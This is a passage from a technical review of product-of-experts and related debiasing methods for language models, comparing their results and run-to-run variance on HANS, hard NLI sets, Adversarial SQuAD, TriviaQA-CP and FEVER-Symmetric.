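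| BERT, learned-mixin | 64.0 | 57.5 to 68.0 | 84.3 |
| BERT, learned-mixin +H | 66.2 | 60.6 to 68.6 | 84.0 |
| Recurrent, plain training | 50.6 | 49.8 to 51.1 | 78.7 |
| Recurrent, weight 1 − b(y) | 52.9 | 51.6 to 53.9 | 77.0 |
| Recurrent, product of experts | 53.7 | 52.0 to 55.6 | 76.6 |
| Recurrent, learned-mixin | 51.7 | 50.6 to 52.3 | 78.1 |
| Recurrent, learned-mixin +H | 53.4 | 52.0 to 54.8 | 74.5 |

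With BERT, simple weighting scored higher than the product of experts on HANS and lost less accuracy on MNLI, even though it is the cruder method and did poorly on the planted shortcuts.

The gains are comparable to the variation between runs. Product-of-experts training raised BERT's average by 5.5 points, but scores varied by up to 8 points across runs of plain training and by up to 11 across runs of product-of-experts. The worst product-of-experts run scored below the average for plain training. Comparing a single run of each method could therefore produce almost any ranking.

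Averaged over eight runs, the product's 5.5-point gain over plain training has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the improvement is probably real. But the 1.3-point difference between weighting and the product could easily be chance, and so could the 1.6-point difference between learned-mixin and plain training. The entropy penalty's gain is harder to judge because Clark and colleagues chose the penalty weight using HANS itself. They suspect that combining two models makes BERT's results on HANS even less stable.

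The recurrent network's scores vary much less, since nearly all its runs stay close to 50%. Product-of-experts training raises its score by three points, which is clearly more than the variation between runs, but the result is still less than four points above guessing.

### Other experiments with word overlap

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged their results over four runs. Product-of-experts training raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 66.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by only 0.3 points. Weighting the examples again worked better, with the debiased focal loss reaching 69.3% on HANS. That rose to 72.0% when they chose the loss's exponent on HANS, as Clark and colleagues had done with the penalty weight.

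*Mind the Trade-off* uses a nonlinear classifier on similar overlap features as its bias-only model. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 61.1% with plain training, 69.2% with product-of-experts and 64.9% with learned-mixin, including its published entropy penalty. The standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each debiasing method.

As a control for learned-mixin's small gain, the same paper tests self-distillation, which trains a second BERT on the probabilities predicted by a plainly trained one, without a bias-only model. This raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so a gain of three or four points is weak evidence that a method has removed the shortcut.

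He et al. report F1 for each class, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers of that class that are right) and recall (the share of examples of that class that the model finds). A model that always answers "entailment" on HANS has an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. The table gives BERT's F1 for entailment, followed by its F1 for non-entailment. The last column gives accuracy, which follows from the two scores because half the examples in each part of HANS are entailments.

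| Training method and bias-only model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 | 52% |
| Product, hypothesis-only | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 | 67% |
| Product, bag of words | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 | 65% |
| Product, hand-made features | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 | 69% |
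| Removing easy examples, hand-made features | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 | 51% |

The hand-made features, which include word overlap, give the best overall result, as one would expect. Oddly, training against the hypothesis-only model gave the highest scores on the lexical overlap examples, even though that model never reads the premise and so cannot detect overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no such benefit with a hypothesis-only model. Their product of experts scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below plain training.

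Part of He and colleagues' gain may not come from the bias-only model. They trained BERT for twice as many epochs with the product of experts as without it, and their plain BERT scored 52%, about ten points lower than in the experiments above.

The two older networks gained little. With the hand-made features, their F1 scores imply overall accuracies of about 52% for Decomposable Attention and 53% for ESIM. For Decomposable Attention this is partly unavoidable, because the model ignores word order and so can't tell "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", even when training discourages the shortcut. He and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining adds to the effect of the product of experts.

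### What the averages hide

Two product-trained BERTs with similar totals can behave very differently. The model of Clark and colleagues is right on 64.7% of the entailed examples and 71.2% of the non-entailed ones. For the model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the figures are 96.0% and 36.6%. (Sanh and colleagues list the last figure as 33.3%, which does not fit the reported total.)

The next table splits Clark and colleagues' BERT results by rule, with accuracy on entailed examples first.

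| Training method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.3 / 49.0 | 99.6 / 7.9 | 99.3 / 22.3 | 98.4 / 26.4 |
| Weight 1 − b(y) | 67.9 / 77.4 | 84.3 / 44.9 | 81.0 / 59.6 | 77.7 / 60.6 |
| Product of experts | 53.7 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 62.9 | 70.9 / 69.2 | 64.7 / 71.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 95.6 / 55.4 | 99.5 / 8.3 | 99.1 / 26.0 | 98.1 / 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 92.0 / 65.0 | 98.2 / 13.3 | 98.0 / 30.5 | 96.1 / 36.2 |

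Under plain training, the model accepts nearly all of the valid entailments. After product-of-experts training, it rejects a third of them. It may have learned the task better or just learned the opposite rule, that high word overlap means "not entailed".

When He and colleagues removed the training examples that the hand-made features predict correctly, BERT learned something close to the opposite of the shortcut. It was right on about 98% of the non-entailed examples and 4% of the entailed ones. The product-trained model is far from that. It answers "entailment" on 65% of the entailed examples and 29% of the non-entailed ones, a gap of 36 points. A model that ignored the content would have a gap of zero, whether it followed the shortcut or its opposite. Plain training gives a gap of 25 points, so the product seems to have taught the model something that plain training did not.

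The corresponding gap for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product-trained model is 33 points. By this measure, the two product-trained models distinguish entailed from non-entailed examples about equally well, and differ mainly in their threshold for answering "entailment". Weighting does slightly better in both sets of experiments, with gaps of 38 and 39 points.

On the lexical overlap examples, plain BERT already gets half of the non-entailed cases right, and its accuracy is 45 points higher on the entailed ones. Product-of-experts training narrows this gap to 35 points but lowers overall accuracy on these examples from 72.7% to 67.5%. All of its gain on HANS comes from the subsequence and constituent examples, where plain BERT answers "entailment" almost regardless of the content.

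The formula for the optimum suggests why. An ideal main model's probabilities are the true label probabilities divided by b. Within each part of HANS, the overlap features are much the same for entailed and non-entailed examples, so b is too, and dividing by it lowers the odds of entailment by roughly the same factor throughout. This changes how often the model answers "entailment" but not which examples it ranks as more likely to be entailed. It helps where plain BERT labels nearly everything "entailment" and can hurt where BERT already separates entailed from non-entailed examples. An overconfident bias-only model makes the factor too large, and Xiong and colleagues found that the usual word-overlap model is overconfident.

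Real training may also improve the model's ranking of the examples, but accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would require a comparison across all possible thresholds for answering "entailment".

After product training, the recurrent network answers "entailment" less often on the lexical overlap examples, but it does not reliably distinguish the entailed examples from the non-entailed ones. It answers "entailment" on 78% of the entailed examples and 82% of the non-entailed ones.

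*Mind the Trade-off* also questions whether debiasing methods in general improve language understanding or merely bias models in another direction, and judging by these figures, they do both.

### The hypothesis-only hard sets

For the hard sets, the bias-only model reads only the hypothesis. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested BERT and InferSent, an older recurrent network that encodes each sentence separately, as main models. MNLI's official hard sets require submission to an online system, so they built their own hard sets from the development data in the same way. The table gives their results, using the mismatched development data for MNLI.

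| Main model and training method | SNLI | Hard SNLI | MNLI | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain training | 90.53 | 80.53 | 84.53 | 77.55 |
| BERT, product of experts | 90.11 | 82.15 | 84.85 | 79.23 |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 89.57 | 83.01 | 84.85 | 78.92 |
| InferSent, plain training | 84.24 | 68.91 | 69.99 | 56.53 |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.35 | 73.69 | 65.85 | 59.14 |
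| InferSent, debiased focal loss | 73.54 | 73.05 | 61.12 | 59.05 |

Product-of-experts training raises BERT's accuracy on the hard sets by one to three points, with little or no loss of in-distribution accuracy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who submitted only their best models to the official hard MNLI test sets, found a gain of about one point. *Mind the Trade-off* reports a larger gain, from 76.8% to 79.8% on the matched set and from 75.9% to 78.7% on the mismatched set, with in-distribution accuracy down by just under a point. Learned-mixin reached 79.2% and 78.2%, but lost almost four points in-distribution.

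These gains are harder to interpret because the hard sets contain only examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Its answer always rules out one label, whereas on a neutral test set the hypothesis would carry no information about the label beyond its meaning. A model that avoids the classifier's answer and guesses between the other two labels would be right half the time. As on VQA-CP, a model can score higher by overcorrecting for the bias.

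InferSent's results look partly like overcorrection. The hard set makes up about a third of the SNLI test set, so accuracy on the other two thirds can be estimated from the two SNLI columns. With the product of experts, InferSent gained 4.8 points on the hard examples and lost about 8 on the others. With the debiased focal loss, it gained 4.1 and lost about 18. BERT's gain and loss with the product of experts were much closer in size, at 1.6 and about 1.4 points.

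The test by He and colleagues, which adds an irrelevant "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, involves no such selection. Plain BERT almost stopped recognizing entailment, with an F1 of 2.4 for that class. Training BERT in a product with a hypothesis-only model raised this to 7.3, and with the bag-of-words model to 17.9. The odd phrase may confuse a model in other ways, as He and colleagues note, but the product clearly did not make BERT robust to an irrelevant "not".

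To test transfer, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and evaluated it on ten datasets other than MNLI, which shares many of SNLI's shortcuts. Product-of-experts training improved accuracy on all ten, by 1.1 points on average and by 3.8 on SciTail. However, they adjusted the strength of the bias-only model separately for each dataset, using that dataset's development data. The gains were therefore obtained with some labelled examples from the target dataset, which the method is not supposed to need.

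### Several bias-only models at once

MNLI contains both the hypothesis-only and the word-overlap shortcuts, and training a model to avoid one does not stop it from using the other. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against each bias-only model separately, and then against both together by multiplying the probabilities of all three models. They preferred this to using a single bias-only classifier with all the features, which could also have learned relations between the two kinds of cue.

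| Bias-only model in the product | MNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 84.53 | 77.55 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis-only | 84.85 | 79.23 | 60.4 |
| Word overlap | 84.55 | 77.90 | 66.3 |
| Both | 84.39 | 78.61 | 68.0 |

Training against the hypothesis-only model improves accuracy on the hard set but not on HANS, and training against the overlap model does roughly the reverse. Training against both models raises accuracy by 1.1 points on the hard set and 6.2 points on HANS, and barely changes accuracy on MNLI.

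Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected a slight loss on each test, since the main model is trained to meet two demands at once. On the hard set, the joint product did score 0.6 points lower than the hypothesis-only product. On HANS it scored 1.7 points higher than the overlap product, but this may be chance, since the standard deviations over a few runs were 1.2 and 0.6 points.

The two models probably combine well because they rely on different cues. The same result shows that the method offers little protection against shortcuts that nobody has modeled.

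### Combining the product with generated data

Another approach is to change the training data so that the shortcut predicts the label less well. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write new NLI examples, then used a separate NLI model to filter out those whose labels looked doubtful.

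They then removed examples that strengthen a shortcut. For each simple feature, such as a word, the length of the hypothesis or the amount of overlap, they compared how often a label occurs with the one third expected by chance:

z = (share of the label − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n),

where n is the number of examples with the feature. If "not" occurs in 900 examples and half of them are contradictions, z is 10.6, far more than chance would produce. The filter builds up a dataset in batches and rejects new examples that combine a label with one of its highest-scoring features. It would have rejected about 85% of the first generator's SNLI-style output, so Wu and colleagues trained the generator further to avoid such examples.

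This method changes the data and product-of-experts training changes the loss, so they could combine the two. The table shows BERT's accuracy with the version of the generated data that they chose for the combination on each dataset. The hard MNLI column is for the matched test set.

| Training method | Hard SNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, original data | 80.3 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
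| Product, original data | 82.9 | 77.5 | 63.4 |
| Plain training, with generated data | 82.8 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Product, with generated data | 84.5 | 80.0 | 68.8 |

On hard SNLI, product-of-experts training and the generated data each add about 2.5 points, and using both adds 4.1. The combination lowered in-distribution accuracy on SNLI from 90.5% to 87.7% but raised it on MNLI by about a point.

The HANS scores warrant more caution. Wu and colleagues ran the product of experts only once in each setting because tuning it took a lot of resources. Plain training with generated data had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over five runs, about as large as the 5.4-point gain from adding generated data to the product of experts. Their plain BERT also scored 7 to 8 points lower than the plain BERT of Clark and colleagues, although both were trained on MNLI. Their product of experts scored 63.4%,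 nine points above their own baseline but only one point above Clark and colleagues' baseline, so HANS scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

### Whether HANS still separates methods

With BERT, most debiasing methods now score about the same on HANS. *DBR* (2025), which introduces divergence-based regularization, compares a version of it with published results. Seven methods in the comparison, including a product of experts, score between 67.4% and 68.7% on HANS. That 1.3-point range is much smaller than the 3.7-point standard deviation across Clark and colleagues' product runs. The same seven methods range from 80.7% to 84.2% on MNLI, so they differ more in how much MNLI accuracy they lose than in how much HANS accuracy they gain.

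The test can still detect whether debiasing has any effect. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for shortcuts. A language model proposes surface patterns as short executable tests, and statistical checks keep those that predict a label. Another model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, which shows whether a trained classifier depends on that pattern. On MNLI, the procedure recovered the known overlap and negation shortcuts. Of the ten patterns it kept, nine influenced BERT and six influenced RoBERTa.

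Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns as features for a bias-only model. Over three runs, product-of-experts training raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% for BERT (standard deviation 4.1 points) and from 74.5% to 78.0% for RoBERTa (standard deviation 1.1 points). The RoBERTa gain is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the variation between runs.

Better pretraining matters more than the choice of loss. RoBERTa with plain training beats every BERT trained with product of experts described here. Wu and colleagues found the same with larger models, where plain training gave 75.7% for RoBERTa-large and 76.3% for ALBERT-xxlarge, another successor of BERT.

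A good HANS score does not imply robustness to other difficult examples. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their models on ANLI, a later dataset of examples that people wrote to fool NLI models. The product-trained RoBERTa scored between 27% and 32% on its three parts, below the 33% expected from guessing.

There appear to be no published HANS scores for the frontier language models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use HANS to test smaller models that they fine-tune on MNLI, such as Llama-2-7B in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025).

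Fine-tuned models of that size still learn shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some cases began with a suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time in training and always misleading in the test. Accuracy was 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one. Their remedy, which uses written advice about which cues to trust as an extra training signal, raised accuracy with misleading suggestions to 45.2%. A bias-only model that reads only the suggestion would be easy to build for this task, but Gao and colleagues did not include a product of experts in their comparison.

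## Results on question answering and fact verification: Adversarial SQuAD and FEVER

Product-of-experts training also raises out-of-distribution scores in question answering and fact verification, but the gains range from one point to ten. Differences in the bias-only model and the makeup of the test set probably explain much of this range.

### The loss when the answer is a span

A SQuAD answer is a stretch of the passage, so Clark and colleagues use one product for its first word and another for its last, with every word in the passage as a possible label. Each product has its own bias-only model. For the start, the combined distribution is

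q_start(i) = p_start(i) b_start(i) / Σ_j p_start(j) b_start(j),

and likewise for the end. If the correct answer runs from word s to word e, the loss is −log q_start(s) − log q_end(e).

The bias-only model scores whole sentences by their similarity to the question, so all the words in a sentence have the same score.

Suppose a passage has five sentences of 20 words each. The bias-only model gives 60% to the sentence most similar to the question and 10% to each of the others, or 3% per word in the similar sentence and 0.5% per word elsewhere. If the main model gives 50% to a start word in the similar sentence and 50% to one in another sentence, the product changes these to 86% and 14%. Under plain training, the loss for the start word would be 0.69 whether the answer was in the similar sentence or the other one. With the product, the loss is 0.15 if the answer is in the similar sentence and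 1.95 if it is in the other, so in the second case the main model has to find stronger evidence for the correct sentence.

The bias-only probabilities cancel when comparing two words in the same sentence, so even if the bias-only model is certain which sentence contains the answer, the main model still has to learn which words in that sentence answer the question.

### Measuring similarity with TF-IDF

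TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its standard form, the weight of a word in a text is

(number of times the word occurs in the text) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of texts in a collection and n is the number of them that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 sentences, a word found in 10 of them has a weight of 4.6 per occurrence, while a word found in 900 has a weight of only 0.1. Two texts are similar if they share words with high weights.

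The sentences that AddSent inserts score high on this measure by design. The one about NBC, for instance, shares the words "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the question about ABC.

Clark and colleagues also tried a filtered bias-only model that ignores pronouns and numbers, because the planted sentences in Adversarial SQuAD never contain a pronoun or number from the question. A sentence that repeats a year from the question, for instance, cannot be the planted one. If the bias-only model counts matching numbers, training discourages the main model from relying on them, even though they are a reliable guide on this test set. With the filter, the main model can still learn to use them. The filtered version requires no test examples, but it does require knowing how Jia and Liang constructed them, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it is more closely tailored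 to the test set.

### Scores on Adversarial SQuAD

The main model is a modified version of BiDAF, a recurrent network that uses attention to relate the words of the question to those of the passage. The table gives F1 scores for both bias-only models.

| Training method | Filtered: AddSent | Filtered: AddOneSent | Filtered: SQuAD | Unfiltered: AddSent | Unfiltered: AddOneSent | Unfiltered: SQuAD |
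|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Weight 1 − b(y) | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 | 42.7 | 53.8 | 80.5 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 55.7 | 78.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 | 42.0 | 53.5 | 80.5 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 58.3 | 74.1 |

With the filtered bias-only model, the product of experts gains 4.6 points on AddSent and loses 2.0 on SQuAD. The 4.6 is from the paper's table, while its text gives a gain of up to 3 points. Sanh and colleagues miscopied the product's AddSent score as 57.6 instead of 47.2, which makes the gain look more than three times as large.

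Without the filter, the product of experts gains only 1.9 points on AddSent. More than half of the gain with the filter therefore depends on knowing how the test set was made. The SQuAD scores are also lower without the filter, presumably because matching numbers and pronouns are often real evidence for an answer.

Learned-mixin +H has the highest adversarial scores and the largest losses on SQuAD. Clark and colleagues chose its penalty weight on the test data, and without the penalty the gate stays nearly closed and the gain disappears. Adversarial SQuAD, like VQA-CP, may also reward overcorrection. Its planted sentence is always wrong and always resembles the question, so a main model that avoids such sentences would do better on the adversarial sets and worse on SQuAD. Learned-mixin +H fits this pattern, but it still scores 75.9 on SQuAD, where the sentence resembling the question often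 contains the answer, so it cannot be avoiding such sentences consistently.

Weighting the examples has almost no effect, probably because the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly over the words of a sentence. In a 20-word sentence, the correct word cannot have a bias-only probability above 5%, even if the model puts all its probability on that sentence. The weight 1 − b(y) is then between 0.95 and 1 for every such example, so training is nearly the same as plain training. The product avoids this problem because it depends on the ratio between the probabilities of different words, which can be large even when the probabilities are all small.

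Most of the gap between SQuAD and AddSent remains after debiasing. It is 38 points with plain training, 31 with the product with the filtered model, and 24 with learned-mixin +H, partly because learned-mixin +H scores lower on SQuAD. Clark and colleagues note that adding similar distracting sentences to the training data would easily solve the test. They wanted to see how much general knowledge of the shortcut could help without such examples.

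A stronger main model helps about as much as the best debiasing method. On AddSent, the plainly trained BERT of Sanh and colleagues beats every method in the table, but the comparison favors BERT because their version of AddSent contains sentences chosen to fool BiDAF models. On AddOneSent, which has no such bias, BERT scores five points above the plain BiDAF model but two points below learned-mixin +H with the filter.

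### TriviaQA-CP: answers of a kind missing from training

Clark and colleagues built TriviaQA-CP from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions paired with documents. One version holds out questions about locations, and the other holds out questions about people. A model trained without location questions can learn that a place name is never the answer.

To make these datasets, the researchers sorted the questions by whether they asked about a person, a location or something else. They first assigned rough labels using hand-written patterns, such as "What is the family name of...", and by looking up the answers in Yago, a database of entities. They then trained a recurrent network on these labels. Finally, one researcher labeled 1,100 questions by hand, and they used these to train a linear classifier that combined the network's predictions with the Yago lookups.

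The final classifier was about 94% accurate. It missed about 5% of the location questions, so they probably still make up roughly 1% of the training data for the location test. For each question, Clark and colleagues kept one passage of at most 400 tokens that contained the answer.

The bias-only model predicts the answer's position from entity tags, which a standard tagger assigns to names of people, places and organizations in the passage. Words without a tag receive the average score of the tagged words. Without this rule, the bias-only model would also learn that answers are usually names, and the main model would learn less of this pattern, which also holds in the test data.

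The gradient explains how the product can help even though the training data contain almost no location questions. For a wrong word, the gradient on the main model's score equals q, the word's combined probability. The bias-only model already gives place names a low probability, so q is small for them and training does little to lower their scores in the main model. The main model can then apply what it learned from other questions to questions about places.

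The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match a correct answer. The in-distribution scores cover the kinds of questions that remain in the training data.

| Training method | Location questions | In-distribution | Person questions | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 41.2 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 55.3 |
| Weight 1 − b(y) | 40.1 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 55.4 |
| Product of experts | 44.4 | 60.0 | 40.6 | 55.2 |
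| Learned-mixin | 41.2 | 61.6 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 47.8 | 57.7 | 44.4 | 54.8 |

Product-of-experts gains 3.2 points on location questions and 0.9 on person questions, with no clear loss in-distribution. Learned-mixin +H gains 6.5 points on location questions and 4.7 on person questions, and loses 1.5 and 0.4 points in-distribution, but its penalty weights were again tuned on the test questions.

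Clark and colleagues suggest that the gains on person questions are smaller because the main model has trouble telling people from organizations and other groups. It may therefore never learn a strong rule against answering with a person, so there is less bias to correct.

The smallest differences may be chance. The person test has 2,865 questions, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points, as large as the product's gain. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. In the location experiment, learned-mixin's gate was nearly closed, which should make it behave much like plain training, yet it scored 2.4 points higher than plain training in-distribution. If that difference is noise, the product's 3.2-point gain on location questions is also uncertain.

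### Claim-only models for FEVER

For FEVER, the bias-only model takes only the claim as input, which makes sense only if the evidence is needed to determine the label. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER's three labels was 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence added.

The same comparison gave the opposite result on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, which also pair claims with a second text. RoBERTa did better without the second text, which does not serve as evidence in those datasets. Training in a product with a claim-only model would be a poor choice for them because it would reduce the main model's reliance on the claim, the most informative part of the input.

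The FEVER studies use different claim-only models. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a small network with three hidden layers and train it jointly with BERT, their main model. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the claim-only model represents each word as a vector and keeps only the largest value in each vector position across the words, which discards word order. A small classifier then predicts the label from the resulting vector. The claim-only model trains first and stays frozen while BERT trains. Xiong and colleagues follow the same design.

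Before any of these studies, Schuster and colleagues had tried to weaken the shortcut by weighting the training claims. They first looked for give-away phrases with a measure called local mutual information,

p(w, l) · log[p(l | w) / p(l)],

where w is a phrase and l is a label. The measure is high for phrases that are both frequent and strongly associated with the label. For refuted claims, "did not", "yet to" and "does not" came out on top.

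They then gave every training claim i a weight of 1 + α(i), where α(i) is positive. Let s(w, l) be the weighted share of label l among the claims that contain phrase w. They chose the values of α to minimize

Σ_w max_l s(w, l) + λ‖α‖.

The first term is small when no label dominates the claims that contain a phrase, and the second keeps the extra weights from growing too large. Weighting lowered the share of "did not" found in refuted claims from 83% to 35%, close to the one-third share that an even split among three labels would give.

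### Scores on FEVER-Symmetric

The table gives BERT's accuracy in each study. The first two studies used only version 1 of the test set.

| Study and training method | FEVER development set | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues: plain training | 86.2 | 58.3 | – |
| Phrase weighting | 84.6 | 61.6 | – |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues: plain training | 86.0 | 56.5 | – |
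| Product of experts | 86.5 | 66.3 | – |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.1 | 64.0 | – |
| *Mind the Trade-off*: plain training | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| Phrase weighting | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues: plain training | 87.1 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Product of experts | 84.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.7 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

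On version 1, the gain from product-of-experts training is 9.8 points for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 5.5 for Xiong and colleagues and 3.8 in *Mind the Trade-off*. Accuracy on the development set rises by half a point in the first study and falls by 2.5 to 3 points in the other two.

Sanh and colleagues list the development score of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues as 84.46, which would turn the small gain into a loss of 1.5 points. The published paper gives 86.46, so the lower figure is apparently a copying error.

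Phrase weighting compares well with product-of-experts training. *Mind the Trade-off* tested both methods over five runs. They tied on version 1. Weighting was one point ahead on version 2, which could be chance, and 2.2 points ahead on the development set, far more than the variation between runs. Weighting also needs no bias-only model, but it can correct only for phrases that can be listed by hand or found with a simple count.

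Learned-mixin does slightly worse than product-of-experts on both versions in both studies that tested it. Its gain on version 2 in *Mind the Trade-off* is 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs.

All of these scores leave much room for improvement. Two people who labeled 285 of the symmetric pairs for Schuster and colleagues agreed with the dataset's labels 94% of the time.

### Why the gains on FEVER differ

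No experiment isolates why the gains differ, so the explanations here are inferences. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a gain 6.0 points larger than the one in *Mind the Trade-off*. Their plain BERT scores 1.4 points lower, and their product-trained BERT scores 4.6 points higher.

Chance alone probably does not explain this. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report no standard deviation for FEVER, but product-trained models in the other two studies have standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.3 points. A score of 66.3% is about three standard deviations above those studies' averages. However, Sanh and colleagues' weak-learner version varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and joint training could be similarly unstable.

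The bias-only model is a more likely cause, because the main model can still learn any part of the shortcut that the bias-only model misses. A claim-only model that ignores word order can miss phrases such as "yet to", whose individual words barely predict the label. Schuster and colleagues found that BERT predicts the label from the claim alone four points more accurately than an older recurrent network, so a better claim-only model does capture more of the shortcut.

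The calibration results of Xiong and colleagues also suggest that the bias-only model can explain both differences between the studies. After Dirichlet calibration, which changed only the claim-only model's predictions, their product-of-experts model scored 65.9% on version 1, almost as high as the 66.3% of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and the loss on the development set disappeared.

Joint training may also contribute, but on HANS it did not outperform training against a frozen model. Testing its effect on FEVER would require comparing the two methods with the same claim-only model.

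The third label may also affect the scores. FEVER's training data include claims labeled "not enough information", but the development set of Schuster and colleagues and the symmetric pairs contain only supported and refuted claims, so that answer is always wrong on both. Because the product leaves out the class prior, it can change how often the main model gives this answer. That would change the model's scores even if it compared claims with evidence no better than before. Dirichlet calibration can also shift the balance between labels, so some of its benefit may come from this effect.

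In *Simple but Effective Techniques to Reduce Biases*, an early version of the joint-training paper, Karimi Mahabadi and Henderson (2019) also trained BERT against a model that reads only the evidence. This raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 60.7%, and on the development set from 86.0% to 87.3%. The evidence may contain a shortcut too, which the symmetric pairs also neutralize. But the four-point gain on FEVER-Symmetric is as large as the one *Mind the Trade-off* reported with a claim-only model, so a gain of that size does not prove that the main model has stopped relying on the claim.

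### What the symmetric pairs measure

The test set is small, which limits how precisely it can measure gains. Schuster and colleagues report scores on only the generated pairs, excluding the 239 original ones. That apparently leaves 717 of the 956 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points on a single score. The pairs also come in groups that share sentences, so they carry less information than 717 unrelated pairs would. This imprecision matters less when comparing studies that use the same pairs, since an unusually hard pair affects all of them.

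Leaving out the original pairs also makes the test set asymmetric, because each original claim then appears only with the opposite of its FEVER label, while each newly written claim still appears once with each label. A claim-only model that was right on every original pair would score 33% on the remaining pairs, and one that always gave the opposite answers would score 67%. A main model could therefore gain by learning to predict the opposite of the label associated with the claim, as on the hard NLI sets. Later studies that compare their results with these scores presumably use the same pairs. If so, part of their gain on version 1 may come from overcorrection.

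Version 2 adds new cases and has 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs. Both numbers are multiples of four, which suggests that it keeps the original pairs and restores the symmetry. That would explain why plain BERT, which gets most original pairs right, scores about seven points higher on version 2. It would also help explain why product of experts gains only 1.1 points there in *Mind the Trade-off* and 2.0 points for Xiong and colleagues, because a main model that contradicts the shortcut gains on some pairs in each group of four but loses on the others.

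## What the main model loses and what it still encodes

Product-of-experts training usually lowers BERT's in-distribution accuracy by up to three points, and by more on one paraphrase task. The trained model still encodes the shortcut, often in a form that is easier to extract than after plain training.

### Where the in-distribution loss comes from

Examples that the shortcut solves produce only small gradients, so the main model has fewer examples to learn from. For a BERT trained on MNLI against a word-overlap model, *Mind the Trade-off* traced most of the lost accuracy to these examples.

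The same paper then multiplied the bias-only probabilities back in at test time. This restored the MNLI accuracy of plain training, along with its poor performance on HANS. Training fits the combined distribution to the labels, so the combination should behave much like an ordinary classifier. The full recovery in MNLI accuracy suggests that the main model lacks roughly what the shortcut can supply. It doesn't show whether the main model could have learned another way to solve the examples that the shortcut solves.

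Some loss would remain even with unlimited data, as the theorem of Xiong and colleagues on in-distribution error implies.

In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) argue that part of the loss is unnecessary. They compared a plainly trained BERT with two kinds of bias-only model, one that reads only the hypothesis or claim and one small weak learner. To see which words each model relied on, they took examples that both models got right, removed one word at a time, and measured how much the correct label's score changed. Two annotators judged 1,000 of these comparisons, and their judgments closely matched an automatic similarity score.

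On MNLI, the two models relied on clearly different words in about a third of these examples. In one example, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mostly because of "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. On FEVER, the models relied on clearly different words in about a third of the examples with the claim-only model and nearly half with the weak learner. These differences were most common for supported claims and least common for refuted ones, where BERT tended to use the same cues as the bias-only model.

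Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of these examples wastes training data, but they didn't train a model with the weights restored. They also acknowledge that BERT may be using a different shortcut on these examples. Their conclusion applies less to the product of experts than to fixed weights, because under the product the main model still gets a sizable gradient on an easy example if it strongly favors the wrong label.

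The main model's calibration doesn't get worse. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy on MNLI was 7.7 points after product-of-experts training, compared with 9.0 after plain training.

### A larger loss on paraphrases

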